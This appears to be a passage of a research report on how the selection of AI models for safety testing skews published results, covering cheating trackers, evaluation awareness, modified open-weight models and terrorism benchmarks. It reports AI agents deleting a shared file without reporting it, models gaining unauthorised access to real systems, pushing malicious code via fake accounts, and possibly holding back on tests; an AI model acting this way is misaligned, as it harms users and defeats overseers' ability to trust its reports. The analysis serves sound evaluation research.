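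The extra time is useful only if somebody tests the private model and reports the results to people who can act on them. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has sections on its coverage of unreleased models and on the review before internal deployment.

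Outsiders have had limited means of checking such reports. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says it relied solely on Anthropic's own document. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing and METR kept its conclusions, but future reviews should have different terms. A review of a company's report is also much weaker evidence than an independent test of the model.

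### Why a flagship's behaviour says little about its siblings

A cheaper model is usually less capable than the same company's flagship, so testing what the flagship can do gives a rough upper limit for both, but testing how it behaves does not. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests, one of which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

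The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with three from press reports. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the Claude figures, and Faisal gives the Gemini 3.8 Flash figure. Each is an average over 25 scenarios.

| Company | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
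| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If Gemini 3.8 Flash handled four fifths of the tasks people gave Google's agents and Gemini 4 Neon handled the rest, the agents would cheat about 52% of the time, but testing Neon alone would give a rate of 8%. Some of the difference may be due to Flash's age, since it belongs to an older generation. But Gemini 4 Hydrogen, from the same generation as Neon, still cheated more than twice as often as Neon. Cheating rates varied much less within OpenAI's and Anthropic's model families, so testers can't apply a standard correction to a flagship's score.

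The gap within a family can also depend on what the test measures. Gray Swan estimates that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons has a 1.4% chance of succeeding with GPT-6.2 Astra and a 2.3% chance with Sol. For biological weapons, the estimates are 2.9% and 3.3%. Frontier tests are still useful for finding out what AI can do, but these gaps mean that a company shouldn't use its flagship's good behaviour as evidence about a free or older version.

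### Countries where few people use the flagship

A test of the best model can matter even to a country where most people use a free chatbot. A criminal abroad can use a powerful model to attack a bank in Nairobi, whichever chatbots Kenyans use. But the test is almost no help in estimating how much harmful material the free chatbot gives its users, and a health ministry with a small budget should probably test that chatbot first.

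A Kenyan agency also doesn't have to run the frontier test itself. A model that can break into a network in a British test can probably break into a similar one in Kenya. The agency can therefore rely on AISI's hacking results, though not on British figures for which chatbots people use, since usage varies from country to country.

Language is an exception. Akinode and colleagues found that a newer version of xAI's Grok misunderstood fewer harmful prompts in Amharic than an older version did, and gave more harmful answers. English tests can't show when the best models will be good enough at Amharic to run a convincing scam. An East African government could learn more by paying for Amharic tests than by repeating the English tests AISI already runs.

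### When a model suspects a test

The newest models often recognise that they are being tested, which makes their behaviour harder to interpret. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic looked inside its models for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. But cheema criticizes Anthropic for saying little about whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

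The effect could be large. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests when it suspects a test and 20% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test conversations and 10% of real ones, testers will measure a failure rate of 5.6%, but the rate in real use will be 18.5%.

Awareness of being tested could also make behaviour worse. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems after being told they were in a simulation. A model that treats its environment as simulated may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Even experts with good access can disagree about the cause of a model's behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in follow-up tests, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether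 the improvement came from better training or awareness of the test.

This problem is less serious for tests of capability. A model that completes Cooling Tower has the ability to do so, whether or not it suspects a test. A failure is weaker evidence, because the model might have held back on purpose, so testers should treat its score as a minimum estimate of its ability.

Developers can compare the results of behavioural tests with what the model does elsewhere. OpenAI monitors its models during training and internal use, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Outside testers rarely have such records, but they can make their tests more realistic, for example by removing inconsistencies in files and tool responses that might reveal the test to the model.

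## The case for testing the most permissive models

The main reason to test permissive models is that a person planning a crime can choose whichever model will help. If 99 models refuse and one agrees, that person can use the one that agrees, and making the other 99 stricter wouldn't prevent that. This argument applies most directly to modified open-weight models, which people can run on their own computers without any company monitoring them.

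The argument depends on the wrongdoer knowing that such a model exists, being able to run it, and continuing to look after a refusal. Suppose 100 people each want help with a crime. Ten go straight to a modified model that complies 97% of the time, and 90 ask a mainstream chatbot that complies 5% of the time. About 14 of the 100 get help. If the chatbot's developer cuts that 5% rate to 1%, only about 11 do.

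If half of the people whom the chatbot refuses then find the modified model, about 56 people get help when the chatbot's failure rate is 5% and about 54 when it is 1%, so the developer's work achieves very little. The strength of the weakest-option argument therefore depends largely on how many people give up after a refusal, which no benchmark measures.

### A terrorism test with two modified models

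Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, announced the first results of the Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark in a July press release, *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). In this pilot, the nonprofit graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests based on real terrorist use cases. Twenty-three of the models were open-weight and four were closed. Two of the open-weight models, both modified copies, complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

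Across all 27 models, 57% of responses were full refusals. In another 15%, the model opened with a refusal and then supplied the content, so a careless judge could have reported a refusal rate of 72%. About a third of responses (32%, according to the German broadcaster DW) gave usable help beyond what a web search easily finds.

Two models that comply with nearly everything must raise the average, and it is possible to estimate by how much. If every model answered the same number of prompts, the share of responses that were not full refusals would be:

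without the modified models = (27 × 43% − 89% − 100%) ÷ 25 ≈ 39%

The two modified models therefore add about four percentage points to the pooled figure of 43%, so most of the result comes from models that still had their safeguards. Leaving out the modified models would also lower the share of usable answers from 32% to about 27%, assuming every answer they supplied was usable.

The wording of the requests mattered more. Tech Against Terrorism found that compliance rose from 17% when the user stated a harmful purpose to 42% when the user claimed to be doing research. The research claim also makes the failures harder to interpret, because a genuine researcher might have sent some of the same requests.

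The other 25 models included the safest, Claude and Falcon3 (an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi), and two from the French company Mistral that ranked at the bottom with the modified copies. The average counts each model equally, so the four closed models get 15% of the weight. Closed models have a far larger share of actual use because ChatGPT and Gemini run on them. The pilot's average could therefore greatly overstate or understate the safety of what the public encounters.

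Tech Against Terrorism calls the results a "deliberately conservative floor" because it asked single questions in English and covered only 26 of its 151 use cases. That description fits each model's score, since an attacker who keeps trying would probably get more help. But it doesn't fit the average, which the nonprofit could have raised or lowered by choosing different models.

Individual scores are also rough. Each model gave about 92 responses, so a model whose true failure rate is 50% could score anywhere from 40% to 60% by chance. The uncertainty is even larger because each request came in three versions, which leaves only about 30 distinct requests per model.

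### Three in five

The October round was much bigger. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026) reports that the nonprofit put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models and that three in five failed. A model failed if it gave even "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject", or if it scored below 90 out of 100 on the benchmark.

Failing a model for a single complete answer makes sense when that answer could help someone kill many people. But this rule can fail a model that almost always refuses. Suppose a model gives a complete answer to 1% of requests about mass-casualty attacks. If testers send it 100 such requests, each with the same independent chance of success, the model has a 63% chance of failing. In a group of models like this, about three in five would fail, even though they refuse 99% of those requests. Someone who reads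 only the headline failure rate could easily think that AI models help terrorists 60% of the time.

The figure also changed as other outlets repeated it. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) gives 60% in the text but rounds it up in the headline. *Güvenlik önlemleri kaldırılan 5 yapay zeka modelinden 3'ü terörle ilgili testleri geçemedi* (2026), from Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, applies "three in five" only to models with their safeguards removed.

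The Turkish version is almost certainly wrong. It cites CBS, but CBS, which received the research from the nonprofit, applies the figure to all the models tested. The same agency's English report, carried by The Express Tribune as *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026), does the same and adds that every modified model failed. Kitson agrees.

Neither report gives the number of modified models, and the meaning of the headline depends heavily on that number. The table assumes that there were exactly 130 models and 78 failures, and that every modified model failed.

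| Modified models in the test | Other models that failed | Failure share among other models |
|---|---|---|
| 10, about the same proportion as in July | 68 of 120 | 57% |
| 26 | 52 of 104 | 50% |
| 52 | 26 of 78 | 33% |
| 78 | 0 of 52 | 0% |

The headline alone is consistent with every row, but the July pilot suggests that the bottom row is unlikely. In the pilot, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond public sources. Even if both modified copies were among the 15, so were 13 of the other 25 models, or 52%. October's standard was different, but a single bad answer was also enough for a model to fail. Ordinary models probably account for a good part of the October failures, though counting the modified models among them would show how many.

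The comparison of one model before and after modification is easier to interpret. According to The Express Tribune, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 with its safeguards and about 3 without them. The original refused requests about attacks, terrorist financing and radicalisation, and the modified copy answered them in detail. Falcon3's good result in July therefore can't show what a modified Falcon3 would do.

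### A rule that imitates a motivated wrongdoer

A tester can also take the wrongdoer's point of view without including modified models. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a Safety Index on 1 December, covering 56 models with five evaluations. The company, which compares AI models, says the index simulates how "a motivated actor" could use each one. It tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally, without the extra safety filters a hosting company might add.

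It is reasonable to test closed models with their developers' filters and open-weight models without them. A wrongdoer has to use a closed model through its developer, and the developer's filters are one of the obstacles, but the same person can download an open-weight model and run it without filters. Filters can determine a model's entire result, as they did for two models in *AIR-BENCH Live*.

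But most customers aren't motivated wrongdoers. Suppose a hospital is choosing between a closed model and an open-weight one, each of which refuses 80% of harmful requests without a filter. Both are offered through hosted services whose filters catch three quarters of the harmful requests the model doesn't refuse, so either service would fail on 5% of them overall. Under the index's rule, the closed model's failure rate would be 5% and the open-weight model's 20%. The hospital might reject the open-weight model because of that difference, even though its patients would only ever use the filtered service.

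The 20% would also mislead a police force, because it could be far too low for a determined wrongdoer. The rule excludes added filters but includes the model's own safety training, which a wrongdoer could avoid by using a modified copy. In the example, the hospital's rate is 5% and the wrongdoer's could be close to 100%. The published 20% applies only to someone who runs the original model without a filter. Some organisations do this to keep their data private, and the rule suits them well.

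Artificial Analysis says it wants to help "users and decision-makers" choose models for their own purposes. Buyers could use the index for that if it also included scores for open-weight models with a typical filter in place. They should also look at the separate refusal rate, because the main score is not a failure rate. It includes credit for answering harmless requests, which is useful because a model that refused everything would otherwise come first.

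The index deliberately starts with a narrow set of harms that almost everyone condemns, such as attacks on computer systems, weapons of mass destruction and the abuse of children, and leaves out bias and manipulation. That suits a test designed around someone who wants to cause harm, but a health ministry worried about poor advice to lonely people would learn little from it.

### Willing but less able

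Removing a model's safeguards can damage its other abilities, but the modified copy may still be more useful to a wrongdoer than the original. If Llama's scores roughly reflect how often it complied, the original complied with 3% of requests and the copy with 97%. If usefulness is capability multiplied by compliance, the copy would be about three times as useful as the original even after losing nine tenths of its ability.

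The objection is much stronger for difficult crimes, which require a minimum level of ability. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024. A modified copy may be good enough to write propaganda but still get the chemistry wrong, and a benchmark that counts detailed answers would count both as failures. The copy's score of 3 shows that it complies with requests, but not that its advice works. Testers should have someone check a sample of answers for accuracy before they treat such a score as a measure of danger.

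Larger open-weight models are more capable but need expensive hardware, though a criminal doesn't have to own it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly use such models to power malicious services. One person with technical skill can run the model for customers who only need to pay.

A single copy of a modified model behind a criminal service could have thousands of customers, none of whom would appear in download counts. This partly answers the objection that hardly anyone uses modified models.

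### Help beyond a search engine

A model adds little danger if it only repeats what is already on the first page of search results, however willing it is to answer. To measure what the models added, the nonprofit used software to run web searches equivalent to its July prompts, collected what a competent person might find in a similar time, and compared the models' responses with those results. A third of the responses still gave usable extra help. Nine of the 27 models gave extra help that included accurate, practical content about weapons, and at most two of those nine were the modified copies.

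This is better evidence than a refusal rate, but it is weaker evidence than an uplift study because nobody tried to act on the answers. The single-question format could understate how much a chatbot helps, because a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions, adapt its advice to the user's circumstances and encourage someone who is having doubts.

A search engine isn't the only alternative. Once modified models are in circulation, the useful comparison for any new one is with those already there:

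added help = help from the new model − help from the best alternative

Suppose a wrongdoer could get 20 points of help from a search engine, 40 from an existing modified model and 45 from a modified copy of a new release. The new copy adds 25 points over the search engine but only 5 over the older modified model. A government deciding whether to worry about this release should use the 5-point difference, but a police force estimating what criminals can do today should use the total of 45, because it doesn't matter to victims which model the criminals used.

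Many uncensored models are already available. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* traced the links between models on Hugging Face and identified more than 11,000 uncensored ones. In late September 2026, according to The Express Tribune, the nonprofit behind the terrorism benchmark found more than 29,000 repositories there that advertised uncensored or unprotected models. The two numbers can't be compared to measure growth because the methods differ, and one model can appear in many repositories in different sizes and formats. Neither number measures how many people use the models, or for what. Many users may be researchers, novelists or people who are tired of refusals.

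Adam Hadley, who runs the nonprofit, told CBS that loss of control over AI had in a sense "already happened" because people had broken the safeguards on so many open models. Hugging Face replied that it regularly moderates content that violates its policies, and that some of the nonprofit's recommendations could undermine open research. Meta said its models go through safety evaluations and its policies prohibit harmful use. Meta's answer doesn't address the problem, because someone who has removed a model's safeguards is unlikely to follow its terms of use.

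### What offenders have used

Most of the evidence on terrorism involves ordinary chatbots. In *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, McElroy (2026) reports that a group aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly November 2025 explosion in New Delhi. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes an attacker whom OpenAI had banned from ChatGPT for breaking its usage policies. The attacker opened a second account and kept talking to the chatbot in the period before the attack. OpenAI said the violations hadn't shown the "credible and imminent planning" that would have led it to contact the police.

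That case counts against the weakest-option argument, because the attacker was determined enough to get around a ban but went back to the same chatbot. It also counts against the assumption that a company can easily keep dangerous people away from a closed model.

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of public cases in which AI helped with terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. By July it contained more than 30 cases, linked to at least 11 different tools and more than 70 deaths. These deaths might still have happened without AI.

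There is much less evidence of terrorists using modified models. Counter Extremism Project's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026) describes a user in a pro-ISIS chat who allegedly asked an "uncensored AI" for technical information about explosives. The October research found one extremist chatbot but, according to The Express Tribune, no other evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the tested models. This seems to conflict with the nonprofit's own list of cases. The finding was probably about modified models, or about organised groups and not individuals, but the news reports don't make this clear.

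The records probably exaggerate the role of mainstream chatbots. OpenAI can search its logs after an attack, but nobody keeps logs for a model on a private laptop. Suppose 80 of 100 offenders used mainstream chatbots and 20 used modified models. If investigators discovered half of the mainstream use but only a tenth of the rest, they would record 40 cases involving mainstream chatbots and two involving modified models. Modified models would then make up about 5% of the recorded cases, even though 20% of the offenders used them. ChatGPT would also appear often simply because so many people use it.

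The tests by the Government Accountability Office and CNN suggest that mainstream chatbots can also be helpful enough that offenders have no reason to look for other models. Neither test included a modified model.

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* gives police a good reason to test modified models first when the concern is cybercrime. For terrorism, the recorded cases are a reason to spend at least as much effort testing the ordinary chatbots that attackers have used. Those are also the products whose safeguards a company can still improve.

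## Why published results over-represent some models

Most ministries and police forces rely on safety tests that other people have published, and those tests don't cover models in proportion to their use. This can greatly change the estimated failure rate. Suppose small open-weight models comply with 30% of harmful requests and big commercial chatbots with 8%. If small models make up 60% of the models in published tests but account for 5% of use, the average published failure rate is 21.2% and the usage-weighted rate is 9.1%.

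Published results over-represent some models relative to how much people use them, for several reasons. Some of these reasons have better evidence than others. Researchers have measured the age of tested models quite well, but the idea that striking failures are more likely to be published is mostly a reasonable guess.

| Filter | What it favours | Likely effect on published failure rates | Evidence |
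|---|---|---|---|
| Access and cost | Small, cheap and open-weight models | Probably higher | Some studies give cost as a reason; the overall effect is a guess |
| Provider permission | Closed models with their safeguards on | Lower than without safeguards | Plausible |
| Withdrawal of old versions | Open-weight models, which stay available | Either way | Individual cases |
| Publication delay | Older models | Either way | Good measurements of age, but not of the effect on failure rates |
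| Selective release by companies | Companies and versions with reassuring results | Probably lower | Known gaps in reporting; the effect is a guess |
| Taste for striking failures | Models that fail badly | Higher | Plausible |

### Models that cost little to test

*TriEval* (2026), a small study of bias, toxicity and truthfulness, states more openly than most studies that cost influenced its choice of models. It tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B through a free hosting service, and chose Claude Haiku because it was the cheapest Claude model. It left out GPT-4 and GPT-5 because an earlier study, *DecodingTrust*, had covered the GPT family. But *DecodingTrust* came out in 2023, two years before GPT-5. The sample has no models from OpenAI, which makes the most popular chatbot.

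*Unpredictable Safety* (2026) tested five open-weight models on local computers. It used compressed copies, which need less memory but can behave differently from the originals, and it lists this as a limitation. It also left out the hidden instructions that a product would normally add. The title specifies open-weight models, so a careful reader shouldn't take the paper as a study of ChatGPT.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also used only open models, 13 in total, in their comparison of benchmarks. They started with four popular models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, then added three modified copies and six versions that others had adapted for purposes such as finance. They don't list the lack of closed models as a limitation, though it could affect their finding that the judge mattered more than the prompts. The difference was larger for the modified and adapted models than for the ordinary ones,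 so a sample of mainstream chatbots might have shown a weaker effect.

Failure rates can also be hard to interpret when the models are small. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) ran five benchmarks on 26 open models with at most 4 billion parameters. They chose small models to find out whether benchmarks designed for large models work on small ones. The benchmarks often didn't work. Many answers were neither harmful nor refusals, and some were gibberish, so the ranking of the models depended on how the researchers counted those answers. If 20% of a model's answers are harmful, 20% are refusals and 60% are ambiguous, its failure rate could be anywhere from 20% to 80%.

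A large sample can still over-represent some models. *aiXamine* (2026) tested 121 open and closed models, but chose them by their rank on public leaderboards. This favours high-ranking models, whether or not many people use them.

### What providers allow and withdraw

Outsiders can usually test a closed model only in the form its developer offers. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) found that independent evaluators mainly tested models with safeguards in place, perhaps because they couldn't get other versions. Such tests show how a model behaves for ordinary customers but understate what someone could do with stolen weights. If a researcher sends thousands of harmful requests, the developer could also mistake the researcher for a criminal and close the account, which is another reason to choose a model that runs on the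 researcher's own computer.

When a company withdraws a closed model, as xAI did with two versions of Grok during Akinode and colleagues' study, nobody outside the company can repeat the test. An open-weight model from 2024 can stay in new comparisons as long as someone keeps a copy. Over time, the literature therefore probably includes more results from old open models than from old closed ones.

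### How far behind the best model

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure how outdated the tested models are. Gringras and Salahshoor collected 112,303 records of papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that matched terms such as "LLM" and "ChatGPT". They used an AI model to read the titles and abstracts, and identified 18,574 papers that evaluated named language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding.

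Across the 12,668 of these papers where the comparison was possible, the best model tested scored a median of 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index. That gap is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. It is equivalent to roughly ten months of progress, since the best available model was improving by about 12.5 points a year. The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year, because researchers were moving to better models only about two thirds as fast as the best models were improving.

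Gringras and Salahshoor distinguish two causes of the gap. Temporal lag arises when the tested model is older than the best one available at the time. Tier lag arises when its developer already offered a more capable model from the same family, released within 90 days of the tested one. Suppose a paper tests a small model that scores 120. Its larger sibling scores 128, and the best model on the market, which is newer, scores 140. Of the 20-point gap, 8 points are tier lag and 12 are temporal lag.

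The median tier lag was 12.63 points among the 4,014 papers where a better sibling existed, but this figure depends heavily on one release date. In 2,588 of those papers, the pair was GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which were released exactly 90 days apart according to the study's data. OpenAI's date for GPT-4 makes the gap 91 days, which exceeds the study's 90-day limit, and using it lowers the median to 8.54. The median also isn't evidence that tier lag is common, because it excludes every paper without a better sibling.

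The main result depends heavily on when researchers ran their tests, but only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap fell to 3.83 points when they assumed a full year and rose to 14.84 when they assumed no delay. In the 746 papers that stated a date and had a usable score, the gap was 3.52 points, or between three and four months of progress.

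Those 746 papers may not be typical, since medical papers state a date far more often than coding papers. But the low figure suggests that many researchers start with a fairly recent model, which then ages while they write and publish. For someone reading a paper on the day it comes out, the relevant gap is probably closer to 14.84 than to 3.52.

If a paper identified its model only as "ChatGPT", the main analysis counted it as GPT-3.5 Turbo, even if the paper was from 2025 or 2026, when ChatGPT ran newer models. Choosing the likely model from the paper's date reduces the median gap to 9.01 points, so vague names don't explain most of the gap.

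Readers can easily miss all of this, because an estimated 52.5% of abstracts stated their conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, not about the models tested, and that share was rising. Some of these general claims may be reasonable, since the estimate doesn't distinguish a study of ten leading models from a study of one weak model. Only 21.2% of full papers on models that can reason before answering reported whether reasoning was turned on. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, to fix such omissions.

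The paper didn't test why researchers chose particular models. It suggests that academics may use older models because their grants don't cover API access, but this is a guess.

### Eighteen months in medicine

In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records of medical papers from January 2023 to June 2026. For 5,775 of them, they could calculate how long before publication the newest model named had been released. The mean rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to about 18 months (6.08 quarters) in mid-2026.

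Some increase in the mean lag was inevitable, because models that nobody updates keep getting older. Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated that the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept studying the same mix of model families as in 2023. Switching to newer families offset about 56% of the ageing.

Randomised trials, the most rigorous studies in the collection, tested especially old models. About 62% of the trials that named a model used a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints (papers posted before peer review). Trials of families still in development were no further behind than other studies, which suggests that the choice of model matters more than the slowness of trials. But there were only 22 such trials. The study also groups ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, so a trial that used a newer model but named only ChatGPT may appear to have used an older one.

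The study's concentration index implies that the effective number of model families in medical papers rose from 1.8 in early 2023 to 7.8 in mid-2026. Momentic's October figures for website visits imply an effective number of only about 2.5 chatbots in use. The two numbers aren't quite comparable, because the study counts GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 as separate families but people use both through ChatGPT. Even so, less popular models probably get a larger share of medical research than of actual use.

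Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, looked at where the delay comes from, using 1,845 publications that compared models with each other or with a standard, mainly in health. The median age of the newest model tested rose from 246 days at publication in 2023 to 531 days in 2026. The 2026 figure is close to the 18 months that Bin Tareaf and colleagues found by a different method.

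Most of the delay between a model's release and a paper's publication came before the paper was submitted to a journal. Among 545 articles with usable dates, the newest model in each was a median of 299 days old at submission, and publication took another 137 days. Instant peer review would therefore remove only about a third of the delay. By 2026, 97% of papers whose model had an identifiable successor came out after that successor's release. Gabashvili points out that a successor doesn't necessarily do better on the task being tested, and that the older model may still be in use.

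### What carries over to safety tests

These three studies mostly cover tests of ability, such as whether a model can diagnose a disease. Safety researchers also write up their work, submit it to journals and pay for API access, so the same delays should affect them. For example, the newest of the four standard models in Khan and Hadfield-Menell's comparison came out in April 2025, about a year and a half before the paper. But Akinode and colleagues used the latest stable version of each model they tested in African languages. These examples are too few to establish an average lag for safety research.

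An old capability test tends to understate what AI can do now, because older models are usually less capable, but an old safety test could overstate or understate how often current models fail. GPT-5.2 gave far fewer harmful answers in Amharic than the older GPT-4o, but Grok-4.3 gave more than Grok-3. A regulator therefore can't correct an old failure rate by assuming that newer models are safer.

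*Frontier Lag* also counts testing a company's smaller model instead of its flagship as lag, but that choice isn't a mistake if the smaller model is the one people use.

### Before and after safeguards

Companies can test a model before adding safeguards, after, or both, and the choice affects how dangerous the model looks. Bowen and colleagues demonstrated this with four models current in early 2025. They couldn't get versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with multiple-choice chemistry questions that rarely triggered refusals. They then rewrote some questions as 39 openly dangerous requests and recorded how often each model complied.

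| Model | Correct answers on chemistry | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

The knowledge test alone makes o1 and GPT-4o look equally dangerous, although GPT-4o complied several times as often. The compliance test alone makes o1 look like Claude, although o1 knew more and would be more dangerous if someone got past its safeguards. The compliance rates are rough because they come from only 39 requests, but the gap between GPT-4o and the others is too large to be chance.

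Few companies at the time published results for both the finished model and a version that seldom refused. OpenAI did for o1. Anthropic reported only on a version of Claude that seldom refused, while Google reported only on the finished Gemini 1.5. Meta's statement about weapons didn't make clear which version of Llama 3.1 it had tested, and the report on DeepSeek-V3 had no safety evaluation. Outside testers have had better access since then. For example, AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without the usual cyber safeguards.

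One objection is that a company needs only one good argument that a model is safe, so if the model can't help make a weapon, it hardly matters whether it refuses to. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal rate still helps to show whether the safeguards would work on a more capable successor. One argument may be enough for a decision about a single release, but it doesn't help readers compare two models when one company publishes only capability tests and the other only refusal tests.

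### Results that companies and governments leave out

Governments have sometimes published results without naming the models. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues noted in *HELM Safety*, a 2024 project to standardise safety tests, that AISI had recently done this for five models, though Bowen and colleagues give the number as four. AISI has since named models such as Claude Mythos Preview, but the participants in the joint test led by Singapore still didn't say which of the two models got which result. Withholding names doesn't necessarily bias an average, but it makes the results harder to use.

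Kaiyom and colleagues also checked which of 24 prominent models had published results on five well-known safety benchmarks, from either the model's developer or the benchmark's creators. Only 17 of the 120 model-benchmark combinations had a full, current result, and 16 of those were for models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Thirteen models had no results at all, including GPT-4o and all three Llama 3.1 models. The most direct remedy for this kind of gap is to test every model on the same benchmarks, as *HELM Safety* then did for all 24.

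Company reports were still uneven in late 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, compared what eight companies had each disclosed about tests of one of their leading models.

| Company and model | Biological and chemical risk | Hacking | Automated AI research | Scheming and misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
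| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI, Grok-4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Mentioned without details | Yes | No | No |
| DeepSeek, R1 | No | No | No | No |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, Qwen3-Max | No | No | No | No |

"No" means that the company disclosed no such test, not that it never ran one or that the model is unsafe. But anyone relying on company reports would have learned a lot about three American developers and almost nothing about the Chinese ones. That is a serious gap for an agency in Ethiopia, where Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek has a substantial share of use. If companies publish good results more readily than bad ones, their reports will also make models look safer on average than they are. The table doesn't show whether that happens.

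The best-known evidence that companies select favourable results comes from a leaderboard, not a safety test. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It found that some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

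Even if all 27 versions had been equally good, the best score would probably have been too high. With a typical random error of 10 points in each score, the highest of 27 would be about 20 points above the true value on average. New votes after release would correct some of this error. A company could do the same with safety benchmarks by testing many versions and publishing only the lowest failure rate, though Singh and colleagues' findings aren't evidence that any company has. Inflated leaderboard scores can still affect safety research, because studies such as *aiXamine* use leaderboard ranks to choose models.

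### A taste for striking failures

Outside researchers and journalists have the opposite incentive, since a chatbot that helps plan an attack makes a better headline than one that refuses. Suppose 100 teams each send 100 harmful requests to a model that complies 10% of the time. By chance, about seven teams will find a failure rate of 15% or more. If only those seven publish, the average published rate will be about 16%, even though every team ran an honest test.

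Unremarkable results often go unpublished in other fields, so it is reasonable to worry that the same happens with AI safety tests, but the size of the effect there is unknown. *Frontier Lag* partly checks a related suspicion, that researchers who report failures tend to test weaker models. It found that papers with negative conclusions didn't use models significantly further behind the best available than papers with positive conclusions did. This is some evidence against the suspicion, but it doesn't show whether unremarkable results go unpublished.

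### When an old or open model is the right choice

Some of these imbalances come from good research decisions. Gabashvili warns that a preference for new models shouldn't discourage replication or deliberate tests of old ones. A researcher checking a surprising result from 2024 has to use the 2024 model. Akinode and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo alongside GPT-5.2 partly to see how safety had changed between generations.

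Open-weight models are often the better choice for replication because another team can run the exact copy with the same settings years later. These models also suit studies of the benchmarks themselves, where the main question is whether two judges give different verdicts on the same answers. Khan and Hadfield-Menell didn't need ChatGPT to show that judges disagree, but they would need it to measure the size of the disagreement on ChatGPT's answers.

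The strongest reason to test an old model is that people still use it. A hospital may have built a service on it, or a phone may run a small model without an internet connection. The researcher needs evidence of that use, because a model that was popular when the study began may no longer be in use when the results come out. Download counts are weak evidence, since many people download a model only to experiment with it.

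None of this justifies a general claim about "AI" based on four cheap models. A paper that tests Llama 3 8B can be excellent research on that model, and its abstract should name it.

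## How the models tested change what regulators conclude

Lawmakers also have to choose models, because a law on advanced AI must define which ones it covers. Most definitions rely on the computation used to train a model, its number of users, or its score on a test. Each definition leaves out some models, including some that comply with almost any harmful request. Government testers also choose which models to compare a new one with, and that choice can affect whether the new model looks alarming or ordinary.

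### Laws that count computation

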